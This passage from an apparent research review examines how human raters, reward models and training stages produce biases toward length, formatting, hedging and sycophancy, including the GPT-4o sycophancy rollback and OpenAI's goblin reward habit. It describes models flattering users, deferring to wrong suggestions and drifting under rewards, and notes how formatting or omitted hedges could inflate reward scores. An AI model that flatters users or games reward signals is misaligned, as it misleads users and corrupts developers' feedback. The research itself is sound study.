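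A better test holds the content fixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions in a pair were GPT-4o rewrites. For length, structure, jargon and sycophancy, they paid raters in the United States and Britain to choose between the versions and give their reasons. Three raters judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

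Leaving out pairs with no clear majority, people preferred the longer version only 33.7 percent of the time and the version with more jargon only 20.9 percent. They chose the more structured version close to 90 percent of the time, about as often as the reward models in the study did. Padding alone therefore seems to put people off, and much of the arena preference for length probably comes from what longer answers contain. People still prefer structure when the content is the same, but it's harder to say whether this is a bias, since a list can make the same facts easier to use. GPT-4o was told to make answers "more structured", and it may have improved their organisation as well as their appearance. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Soumik's two annotators had a much weaker preference for markdown.

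Jargon did better in ordinary comparisons than in the rewriting experiment. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4 percent of the time. When only one was structured, it was chosen 65.5 percent of the time. They describe these choices as human, though the collection combines several datasets and may include labels from models. Jargon often accompanies real expertise in everyday answers, which could explain why it wins there but loses when it is the only difference. Having to give reasons may also have made the raters in the rewriting experiment more careful than people who vote quickly.

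Experts can react strongly to length when the content is not fixed. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the comparisons. The researchers therefore had Claude rewrite the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones, by about as much as they had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the rewritten documents. In these pairs, the better document's win rate fell from 70.3 percent to 43.7 percent.

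The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is wide, from 11 to 41 percentage points. Yang and colleagues calculate that if the change reversed only the effect of length, length would account for about two thirds of the better documents' original advantage. But Claude wrote the longer versions afresh instead of padding existing text, and may have used the extra space for useful analysis. The lawyers could have been responding to that analysis or to the impression of thoroughness that a long document gives. In the original comparisons, they were no more likely to choose the better document when the gap in length was larger, so they may have noticed which document was longer but paid little attention to how much longer.

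### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) is the best-known evidence that raters reward sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues labelled the linguistic features of answers in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic, and used a regression to estimate which features people preferred. People tended to prefer answers that matched their beliefs. Sharma and colleagues also found that people sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correct one. Like the arena analyses, the regression can't fully isolate the effect of one feature, because answers that agree with the user also differ in other ways, and the user is sometimes right.

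*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) addresses the last problem. It re-examined three sets of human preferences (HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment) with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that preference data contain "localized agreement pressure" rather than teaching flattery in general. This pressure varies with the subject, the validity of the claim and how the ratings were collected.

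Experiments in which people talk to a chatbot themselves give stronger but inconsistent results. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9 percent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both in imagined situations and in live conversations. They also rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use the model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Raters might therefore enjoy talking to a flattering model without rating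 its advice higher, so the question developers ask them could affect the ratings.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found the opposite tendency. Participants did not know which model or instructions they had been given, and if anything they liked the more sycophantic chatbot less than the standard version. They preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, asking for it 5.6 percentage points more often, but the paper does not attribute this to greater sycophancy. One possible explanation for the conflict is that the studies used different comparisons. A standard chatbot may already agree with people about as much as they like, so more agreement becomes irritating, while a neutral or challenging one agrees less than they would like.

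All three experiments compare whole styles of conversation, so the advice can differ as well as the tone. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o make answers more agreeable without otherwise changing them, raters chose the agreeable version only about half the time. These raters were reading replies to someone else's opinion, so the agreeable answers did not flatter them. Contractors who rank answers to other people's prompts are in a similar position, whereas users who click a thumbs-up are judging replies to their own views. If that difference explains the results, feedback from ordinary users would push a model towards sycophancy more strongly than feedback from contractors.

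## Models before and after training, and developers' own investigations

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o. The new version flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. A year later, the company traced its models' frequent use of the word "goblin" to a single reward. OpenAI could inspect the training itself in both cases, but outside researchers usually have to compare copies of a model from before and after each training stage.

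### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines many reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI initially judged that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

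The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. The updated model's replies flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

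OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and a few worried about its tone. But the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. It had judged their reaction partly by thumbs-up votes, the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to seek, so those votes couldn't show whether users were approving of the wrong thing.

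This is the best-known case of real users' votes apparently making a deployed model more sycophantic, but it is weak evidence about how much the votes contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report training the same model without the new signal. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, simply blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback rewards agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, partly because people prefer answers that match their own beliefs. Thumbs-up votes come from the people who wrote the prompts, but the conjecture still needs to be tested by comparing such users' ratings directly with those of independent raters.

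### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with complaints in November 2025 that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

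The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and responses using the one called "Nerdy" made up 2.5 percent of all responses but contained 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful with language, and that instruction alone might have explained some of the difference.

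OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had generated during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the datasets examined, it tended to score the answers containing either word higher. This figure does not show how often those answers scored higher in individual comparisons, or by how much.

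This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in each. It also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the instruction data for GPT-5.5, along with too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as example answers, so a habit that one reward encourages can grow stronger when those outputs become training data.

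OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex not to mention these creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

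This is strong causal evidence because OpenAI could examine the reward directly, hold the task fixed and watch the habit grow during training. Juzek and Ward's comparison of two Llama models showed that certain words became more common, but not which training stage was responsible. The main thing missing is a second training run that differs only in the reward. The fall in mentions after March can't substitute for that run because retiring the personality also removed the instruction to be playful.

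The goblin case, however, provides little evidence about human taste, because OpenAI designed the reward to produce a certain style, and no rater had to like goblins for the habit to spread. It therefore supports the third link, from a reward to what the policy writes, without involving the first. It also shows that a habit rewarded under one prompt can spread to others, though all the evidence concerns writing rather than judging.

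### When sycophancy appears

A few developers release a copy of their model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training, along with most of the data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three such models to find out when in training sycophancy appears. Their factual test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer after the user objected. The opinion test measured how often it sided with a user who had described their beliefs. The social test measured how often it responded to requests for advice by validating the user, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

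| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Factual | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
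| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there after instruction tuning. The largest late increase on the opinion test was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3. It came from the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which does not use raters' preferences.

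These results count against the common view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in small models. But human raters' tastes could still have entered through the example answers, because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, frontier models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizeable part of the instruction data.

Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for sycophancy. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanied sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly each dataset produced it. Instruction data and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples. They take this as a sign that instruction tuning exposes a model to more sycophancy. But the number of examples is a poor guide to the effect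 of DPO, because DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers scored higher on this measure than the rejected ones.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly and challenged the answers with 11 objections. OLMo 3 gave up 12 percent of its correct answers after instruction tuning and 32 percent after DPO.

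In nearly half of OLMo 3's preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on these pairs alone, it gave up 35 percent of its correct answers. When they swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers counted as better, the trained model gave up only 0.6 percent. They also trained 15 models on answers from various pairs of teachers, and the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the results.

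The researchers found no example in the data of a model abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and only 4 percent of the data was multi-turn conversation. Instruction tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did. This suggests that the model learned from the contrast between the two teachers, which was faint but present throughout the dataset.

The label swap is the clearest evidence here that preference training can cause sycophancy, because the prompts, answers and method stayed the same. But the labels reflected which model was larger rather than human preferences. The effect also depends on the data. Tülu 3 learned from answers by many models, judged by a GPT model, and its sycophancy fell slightly during DPO.

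In their factual test, Yang and colleagues also found a rise at this stage for OLMo 3 and a fall for Tülu 3, but the rise for OLMo 3 was 3.3 points, compared with 20 in the other paper. Their test used objections that escalated to arguments and citations, and the instruction-tuned model already gave in to them 60.5 percent of the time, which may have left less room for an increase. In the pair of checkpoints that Shapira and colleagues compared, the version trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model was also more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned one.

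### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

This dispute goes back to at least 2022, when Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF barely changed this. A year later, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers have been measuring two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. In some trials a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and in others the user objected after the model answered.

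For claims placed before the question, they distinguished how far the claim moved the model from how large a lead the model's own answer had to begin with. Suppose this answer leads B by 1 unit of log-odds in a base model and by 3 in its tuned version. A claim that shifts both models by 2 units towards B will change only the base model's answer. In the models they studied, later training made this lead between two and twenty times as large. A model that rarely changes its answer can therefore be just as influenced by claims as one that changes its answer often, and the same could be true of an LLM judge whose verdicts rarely change.

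Base models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues checked ten comparisons of this kind across model families and datasets, and in 196 of 200 cases the released model ranked the two claims in the same order as its base. Part of the effect had nothing to do with trust, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which mentions an answer without endorsing it, had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

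When the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", however, the base models mostly kept their answers, while every tuned model gave up correct answers more often than its base did. This behaviour was already present after instruction tuning. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3, but it grew at every stage in OLMo 2.

Two studies disagree about whether tuning makes models more likely to follow a suggested answer. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including suggested answers and worked examples with wrong labels. Four of the five base models made at most 4 percent as many switches from a right answer to the suggested wrong one as their tuned versions did. In OLMo 2, the share of correct answers lost rose from 5.3 percent in the base model to 57.7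 percent after instruction tuning, the largest change between any two stages. Yao and colleagues found instead that base models followed a suggested answer more often than tuned ones. The two teams used different prompts, but it is unclear whether that explains the conflict.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception among Gupta and colleagues' base models, following the cues even more often than its tuned version did. Earlier tuned Qwen models had helped filter its pretraining data and had written some of it. Gupta and colleagues could not test whether this was the reason, but in any comparison of base and tuned models, the base model is a useful baseline only if its pretraining data does not already carry the habits of tuned models.

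*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed the process in much more detail, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of development. Each model read a short moral account, such as one by someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers supplied the model's first verdict so that every checkpoint started from the same position, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model reversed the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

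In most of the 30 model lines, models already changed their verdicts before any instruction or preference training, and later stages modestly raised or lowered the average. The timing varied between lines. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra rate of overturned verdicts jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 late in pretraining, within 2,000 steps of the developers adding instruction-style text. In Apertus, a Swiss open model, the rate stayed low until instruction tuning.

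The questions on which a model gave in to pressure depended far more on its own later training. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for the released Tülu 3 8B, after allowing for verdicts that changed even without pressure. Using the model's own preference-trained checkpoint removed 85 percent of the remaining error, while using another model tuned from the same base removed 19 percent. Some of that gap is expected because the preference-trained checkpoint is only one training stage away from the release. Still, someone looking for a model's weak points could be misled by testing another model with the same base and a similar average score.

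### Why comparing before and after may not be enough

A habit that first appears after tuning can still depend on the base model. One measure in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment with swapped instruction data was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, both base models scored close to zero on one version of the test. After their usual instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

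When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most of the OLMo-based models stayed negative and most of the T5-based ones stayed positive. Tuning made the bias appear, but the base model largely determined its direction. Someone who only compared the models before and after tuning would have attributed both changes to the instruction data.

Blank and colleagues ran one half of a similar swap with preference data, and their result suggests the opposite. They trained the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 on OLMo 3's preference data, and its rate of giving in more than doubled, much as OLMo 3's had. For that behaviour, changing the data was enough to reproduce the effect in a model with a different base. Whether a bias comes from pretraining or preference training therefore seems to depend on the bias.

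### Base and tuned models as judges

Researchers could test whether preference training also changes how a model judges by giving the base and tuned versions of one model the same pairs of texts, where the two texts in each pair differ only in length, formatting or tone. No published study appears to have done this. Gupta and colleagues drew on a collection of tests that includes a judging task about the order of answers, but they left that task out because it did not suit their multiple-choice method.

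The closest comparison concerns self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had models judge pairs of answers in which one answer was their own. To allow for quality, they measured how much more often a judge picked its own answers than a panel of three other models did. The difference was 25.6 percentage points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.2 for the tuned version. Across the models they tested, tuning did not make self-preference worse.

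The scores don't prove that tuning removes the bias, because a judge that can't tell good answers from bad may score high without favouring itself. If its answers are better 25 percent of the time and it chooses at random, it will pick them 50 percent of the time and score 25 points. Small models are often unreliable judges, and the smallest tuned model in the study, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, scored 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version.

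Chen and colleagues also gave the models different instructions, showing the base models two worked examples of judging and the tuned models none. A fairer test would show both versions the same examples and first check that each can recognise a clearly better answer. The checkpoints for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are public, so researchers could run this test after every stage of training.

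## Controlled tests of reward models

A reward model learns directly from raters' choices and can score any text, which makes it easier to test than a policy or an LLM judge. Researchers can check it for a bias by comparing its scores for pairs of answers that differ in one feature. To find out whether the bias came from the raters' comparisons, they need to change the comparisons, train a new reward model and test it in the same way.

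Most of these studies report how often the version with the feature gets the higher score. That percentage shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. If a reward model gave every answer with bold type a bonus of 0.01, the bold version would beat an otherwise identical answer every time, but the bonus would almost never outweigh a real difference in quality. Testing whether the feature can raise a wrong answer's score above a right one's is a better guide to strength.

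### Changing one feature at a time

The cleanest changes to an answer are mechanical. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected answers that contained a pattern such as bold type or an emoji and deleted it, producing 200 pairs of answers per pattern. Fein and colleagues tested expressions of doubt by putting the same hedging phrase in front of every answer.

Length, jargon and tone need a rewrite, usually by a language model, and the rewriter changes other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it has to change. Comparing a negative film review with its positive rewrite would therefore measure the effect of fewer typos along with the effect of tone. Their solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turns the negative review into a positive one, then turns the result back into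 a negative one, and the researchers compare the two rewrites. The effect of a positive tone is the average of

r(x, first rewrite) − r(x, second rewrite).

GPT-4o has corrected the typos in both texts, so their effect cancels out.

Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice gives the correct average effect of a feature on the score under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must be the same on average whether it adds or removes the feature, and their effect on the score must not depend on the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model usually adds explanation when it lengthens an answer and cuts explanation when it shortens one. The two versions then differ in quality as well as style, and rewriting twice doesn't remove that difference.

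### Length

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. The oldest, which the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, uses a small language model called DeBERTa. The other four come from Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and were close to the best available. In the length test described earlier, a Llama model attempted each school mathematics problem 100 times. The researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution, and had the Llama model write the longer version of the correct one. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

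| Reward model | Concise correct solution (percent) | Verbose correct solution (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

DeBERTa does no better than guessing when the two solutions are about equally long, so its 83.7 percent reflects a preference for longer solutions rather than skill at mathematics. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and expanding the correct solution made it lose to the wrong one 7.5 to 25 percentage points more often. Some of these added losses may be justified, because a fairly small model wrote the expansions and could have muddled the reasoning while keeping the final answer.

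On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers many subjects, the newer models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. These correlations alone would be misleading. Longer answers in the benchmark are probably better on average, which could hide a tendency to score padded answers lower.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found the more familiar bias, towards longer answers, in four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork collection of comparisons. GPT-4o wrote a longer and a shorter version of each answer using the double-rewrite method. The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1 percent of pairs, while human raters preferred it in 33.7 percent. Since the later Skywork models penalise length, the direction of this bias seems to depend on how the developers prepared the data.

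### Formatting

The test by Zhang and colleagues isolates a surface feature better than any rewrite, because deleting bold type or an emoji leaves the words of an answer unchanged. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the version with the pattern scored higher. With 200 pairs, a result between about 43 and 57 percent is compatible with no preference.

| Pattern | FsfairX | ArmoRM | OffsetBias |
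|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 95.5 | 98 | 77.5 |
| List | 68.5 | 50.5 | 84 |
| Emoji | 15 | 55 | 28 |
| Exclamation mark | 28.5 | 34.5 | 38 |
| Link | 64.5 | 27 | 62 |
| Affirmative opening such as "Sure" | 59.5 | 28.5 | 30.5 |

All three reward models give higher scores to responses with bold type and lower scores to those with exclamation marks, but they differ on most other features. ArmoRM combines separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, which may explain why lists do not affect its overall score, but this did not reduce its bias towards bold type.

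Zhang and colleagues also tested Zephyr, a model trained with DPO, using the log-ratio between the tuned model and its starting version as a score. Zephyr scored the version without bold type higher in 62.5 percent of pairs and the version with an exclamation mark higher in 72 percent. Preference training evidently doesn't produce one fixed set of biases. Someone seeking a higher score could add bold type with some confidence, but would need to know which reward model was in use before adding anything else.

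Bharadwaj and colleagues found that both raters and reward models strongly favored structure in general. The models' choices differed from those of the majority of raters on only about 15 percent of pairs.

None of these results shows whether formatting can outweigh correctness. RM-Bench's Hard setting tests this by giving the worse answer a more elaborate style than the better one. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model trained on Skywork's comparisons picked the better answer 87.6 percent of the time in the Easy setting, where style favours it, and 42 percent of the time in the Hard setting, which is worse than guessing. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models have nearly random accuracy in the Hard setting. So style can cancel out most of a reward model's ability to pick the better answer, at least when the answers are designed to make style and quality conflict.

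*BiasReducer* (2026) tests the same conflict with real votes from Arena instead of designed answers, using cases where people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. These cases are exceptions to the voters' usual taste, so a reward model that had learned that taste perfectly would do badly on them. A low score therefore doesn't distinguish bias in the model from bias in the voters.

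### Jargon and vagueness

In the jargon test, the reward models scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5 percent of pairs, which is close to no preference. This looks like a bias only because people preferred that version in just 20.9 percent of pairs. The reward models did not favor jargon, but they failed to learn that people dislike it when it is needless.

The vagueness test used questions about research on language processing, and three of the authors served as raters. The reward models chose the vaguer version about 61 percent of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. But vagueness is hardly a surface feature here, since GPT-4o was instructed to touch on many aspects without enough detail in one version and to go deeper into the most relevant aspect in the other. The test therefore shows that these reward models undervalue detail, a fault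 of judgement that a writer could exploit only by making the answer worse.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested an agreeable tone. The reward models chose the more agreeable version about half the time, as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6 percent of individual pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choices. Reward models can therefore match people's average preference while making very different decisions on individual pairs.

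The human majority is itself an unreliable standard. Each pair had three raters, and the paper counts a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The reported agreement of 74.1 percent for tone therefore implies that the raters were unanimous on only about 22 percent of the pairs with a clear majority, and the figure for length is about 16 percent. With votes this divided, even a reward model that predicted individual raters well would often differ from the majority of three.

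### Doubt and agreement

Fein and colleagues found the strongest effect with a single hedging phrase, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding it to a correct answer reduced how often that answer beat an unhedged wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five reward models. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the unhedged wrong one only 26.5 percent of the time.

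When both answers were wrong, the reward models nearly always preferred the plain answer to the hedged one. Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged answer in 0.7 to 10 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. The one clear exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on a set of general-knowledge questions, where it chose the hedged answer 62.6 percent of the time.

A reward model that can tell an answer is right could have a good reason to prefer it stated plainly. Fein and colleagues therefore separated the questions on which each model ranked the unhedged answers correctly from those on which it did not. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of the correct answer at least 93 percent of the time on the first group and at least 87 percent on the second, so its preference for confidence hardly depended on whether it could identify the right answer. The plain and hedged versions differed by a fixed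 phrase, so a bad rewrite can't explain this result. The finding suggests that leaving out any sign of doubt is an easy way to raise a score.

To test agreement, the researchers added a sentence to the question in which the user suggested an answer. They used only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models switched to it in 24 to 63 percent of cases:

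| Reward model | Chose the user's wrong answer (percent) | Kept the right answer when the user suggested it (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |

A correct suggestion should not have changed any verdict, because the reward model had already chosen that answer. DeBERTa still switched away from it about 40 percent of the time, so adding almost any sentence to the question may disturb its scores, and its 63.3 percent is weak evidence of deference to the user. The result is much clearer for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which almost never switched away from the right answer when the user agreed with it, but did so more than half the time when the user suggested a different one.

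Reward models also reacted to the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. This is different from the order in which a judge sees two competing answers, since a reward model scores each answer separately. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between positions A and D and measured how much accuracy varied. They reported deviations of 2 to 28 percent, although Skywork-Llama-8B varied by only 0.8 points on one dataset. When the options appeared in ordinary sentences, DeBERTa was more accurate if the correct one came last, while the newer models generally did better if it came first. An applicant or essay writer can't use this effect, because it depends on how someone else words the question.

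### The style of a particular model

A reward model might also favour text that resembles a particular language model's writing. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues calculated a text's per-byte probability under that model and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high value means the text is more typical of that model than of most of the others. They then correlated this value with the reward across 4,800 answers to real users' prompts.

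The correlations were weak. Their average absolute value was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, and the largest was 0.37. All five reward models, including those built on Llama, gave somewhat higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reward model built on Qwen3-0.6B gave slightly lower scores to text typical of Qwen3-0.6B, so the reward models did not simply give higher scores to text typical of related models.

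This part of the study has no paired rewrites, so content varies along with style. An unbiased reward model would show the same correlation if the better answers in the collection happened to sound like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The correlation is the paper's weakest evidence of bias, and no one could yet use it to raise a score reliably.

### African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They took 1,843 pairs of better and worse answers from the original RewardBench and converted the prompts and answers into this variety with two sets of rules, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

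All 17 reward models became less accurate at picking the better answer, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model preferred a refusal in mainstream English but preferred the answer "1234" after the conversion.

The reward models also scored the converted version of an answer 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations lower than the original. They scored mainstream replies higher even when the user had written in African American Language, so training a policy on these scores would reward it for answering such users in a dialect other than their own.

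The conversion may account for much of this gap. Some converted examples contain strings such as "lift eat otha up" and "celebrate divusity", which look more like errors than dialect, and a reward model could mark them down as garbled text. Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, and the pattern disappeared. Six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no clear difference. These texts were mostly social media posts, which the researchers had to score without a prompt, so they aren't an ideal test either. Adding a similar number of misspellings to the mainstream answers would help to separate a penalty for dialect from a penalty for errors.

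*The Dialect Tax* (2026), a follow-up, also provides evidence against a uniform penalty. All but two of the reward models it tested showed a significant difference between dialects, but every model favoured mainstream English on some kinds of task and the African American version on others.

Mire and colleagues suspect that the drop in accuracy comes partly from training data, because the public comparisons used to train these reward models contain very little African American Language. They didn't test this by adding more of the dialect, or try any technical fix. They argue that more data would not be enough and that speakers of the dialect, some of whom may not want a chatbot to imitate them, should help decide how models use it.

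### Whether the comparisons cause the bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the biases in a sample of their reward models' training comparisons. Structured answers won 65.5 percent of the comparisons in which only one answer had structure (see the section on human raters), while the reward models chose the structured version 89.5 percent of the time. The paper suggests that training may have exaggerated a slight imbalance in the data, but the higher figure doesn't require exaggeration, because the two percentages measure different things. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 65.5 percent win rate corresponds to a reward bonus of about 0.64 for structure. A reward model with exactly that bonus would score the structured version higher in every pair where the content was the same.

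A reward model's format preferences can closely follow its training data. In the collection that trained FsfairX, bold type, lists, links and affirmative openings were more common in the preferred answers, while emojis and exclamation marks were more common in the rejected ones. FsfairX's preferences are in the same direction for all six patterns. This suggests that it learned them from the data, but preferred answers could also differ from rejected ones in many other ways.

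Zhang and colleagues started with UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, and deleted every pair that contained bold type or a list. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in format and marked the formatted answer as better. Each row of the table shows how reward models trained on these mixtures treated new pairs.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version scored higher (percent) | List version scored higher (percent) |
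|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14 percent | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35 percent | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70 percent | 88.0 | 77.5 |

The collection had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7 percent is at most about 500 pairs. This result is strong evidence that comparisons can create a format bias in a reward model, but it may exaggerate how easily ordinary raters could create one. In the added pairs, only format can explain the label, whereas in ordinary comparisons many differences could explain each choice. Five hundred votes from people who only lean towards lists would probably have much less effect.

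*Patterning in Practice* found a similarly large effect from changing the weight of existing comparisons. Adjusting the weights according to length alone and retraining the reward model raised its accuracy on the Hard setting of RM-Bench from 42 to 72 percent, but lowered it on the Easy setting from 87.6 to 46.3 percent. The retrained model was therefore more accurate when style favoured the wrong answer than when it favoured the right one. This was a single run, but it suggests that the link between length and winning in the training data caused much of the original bias.

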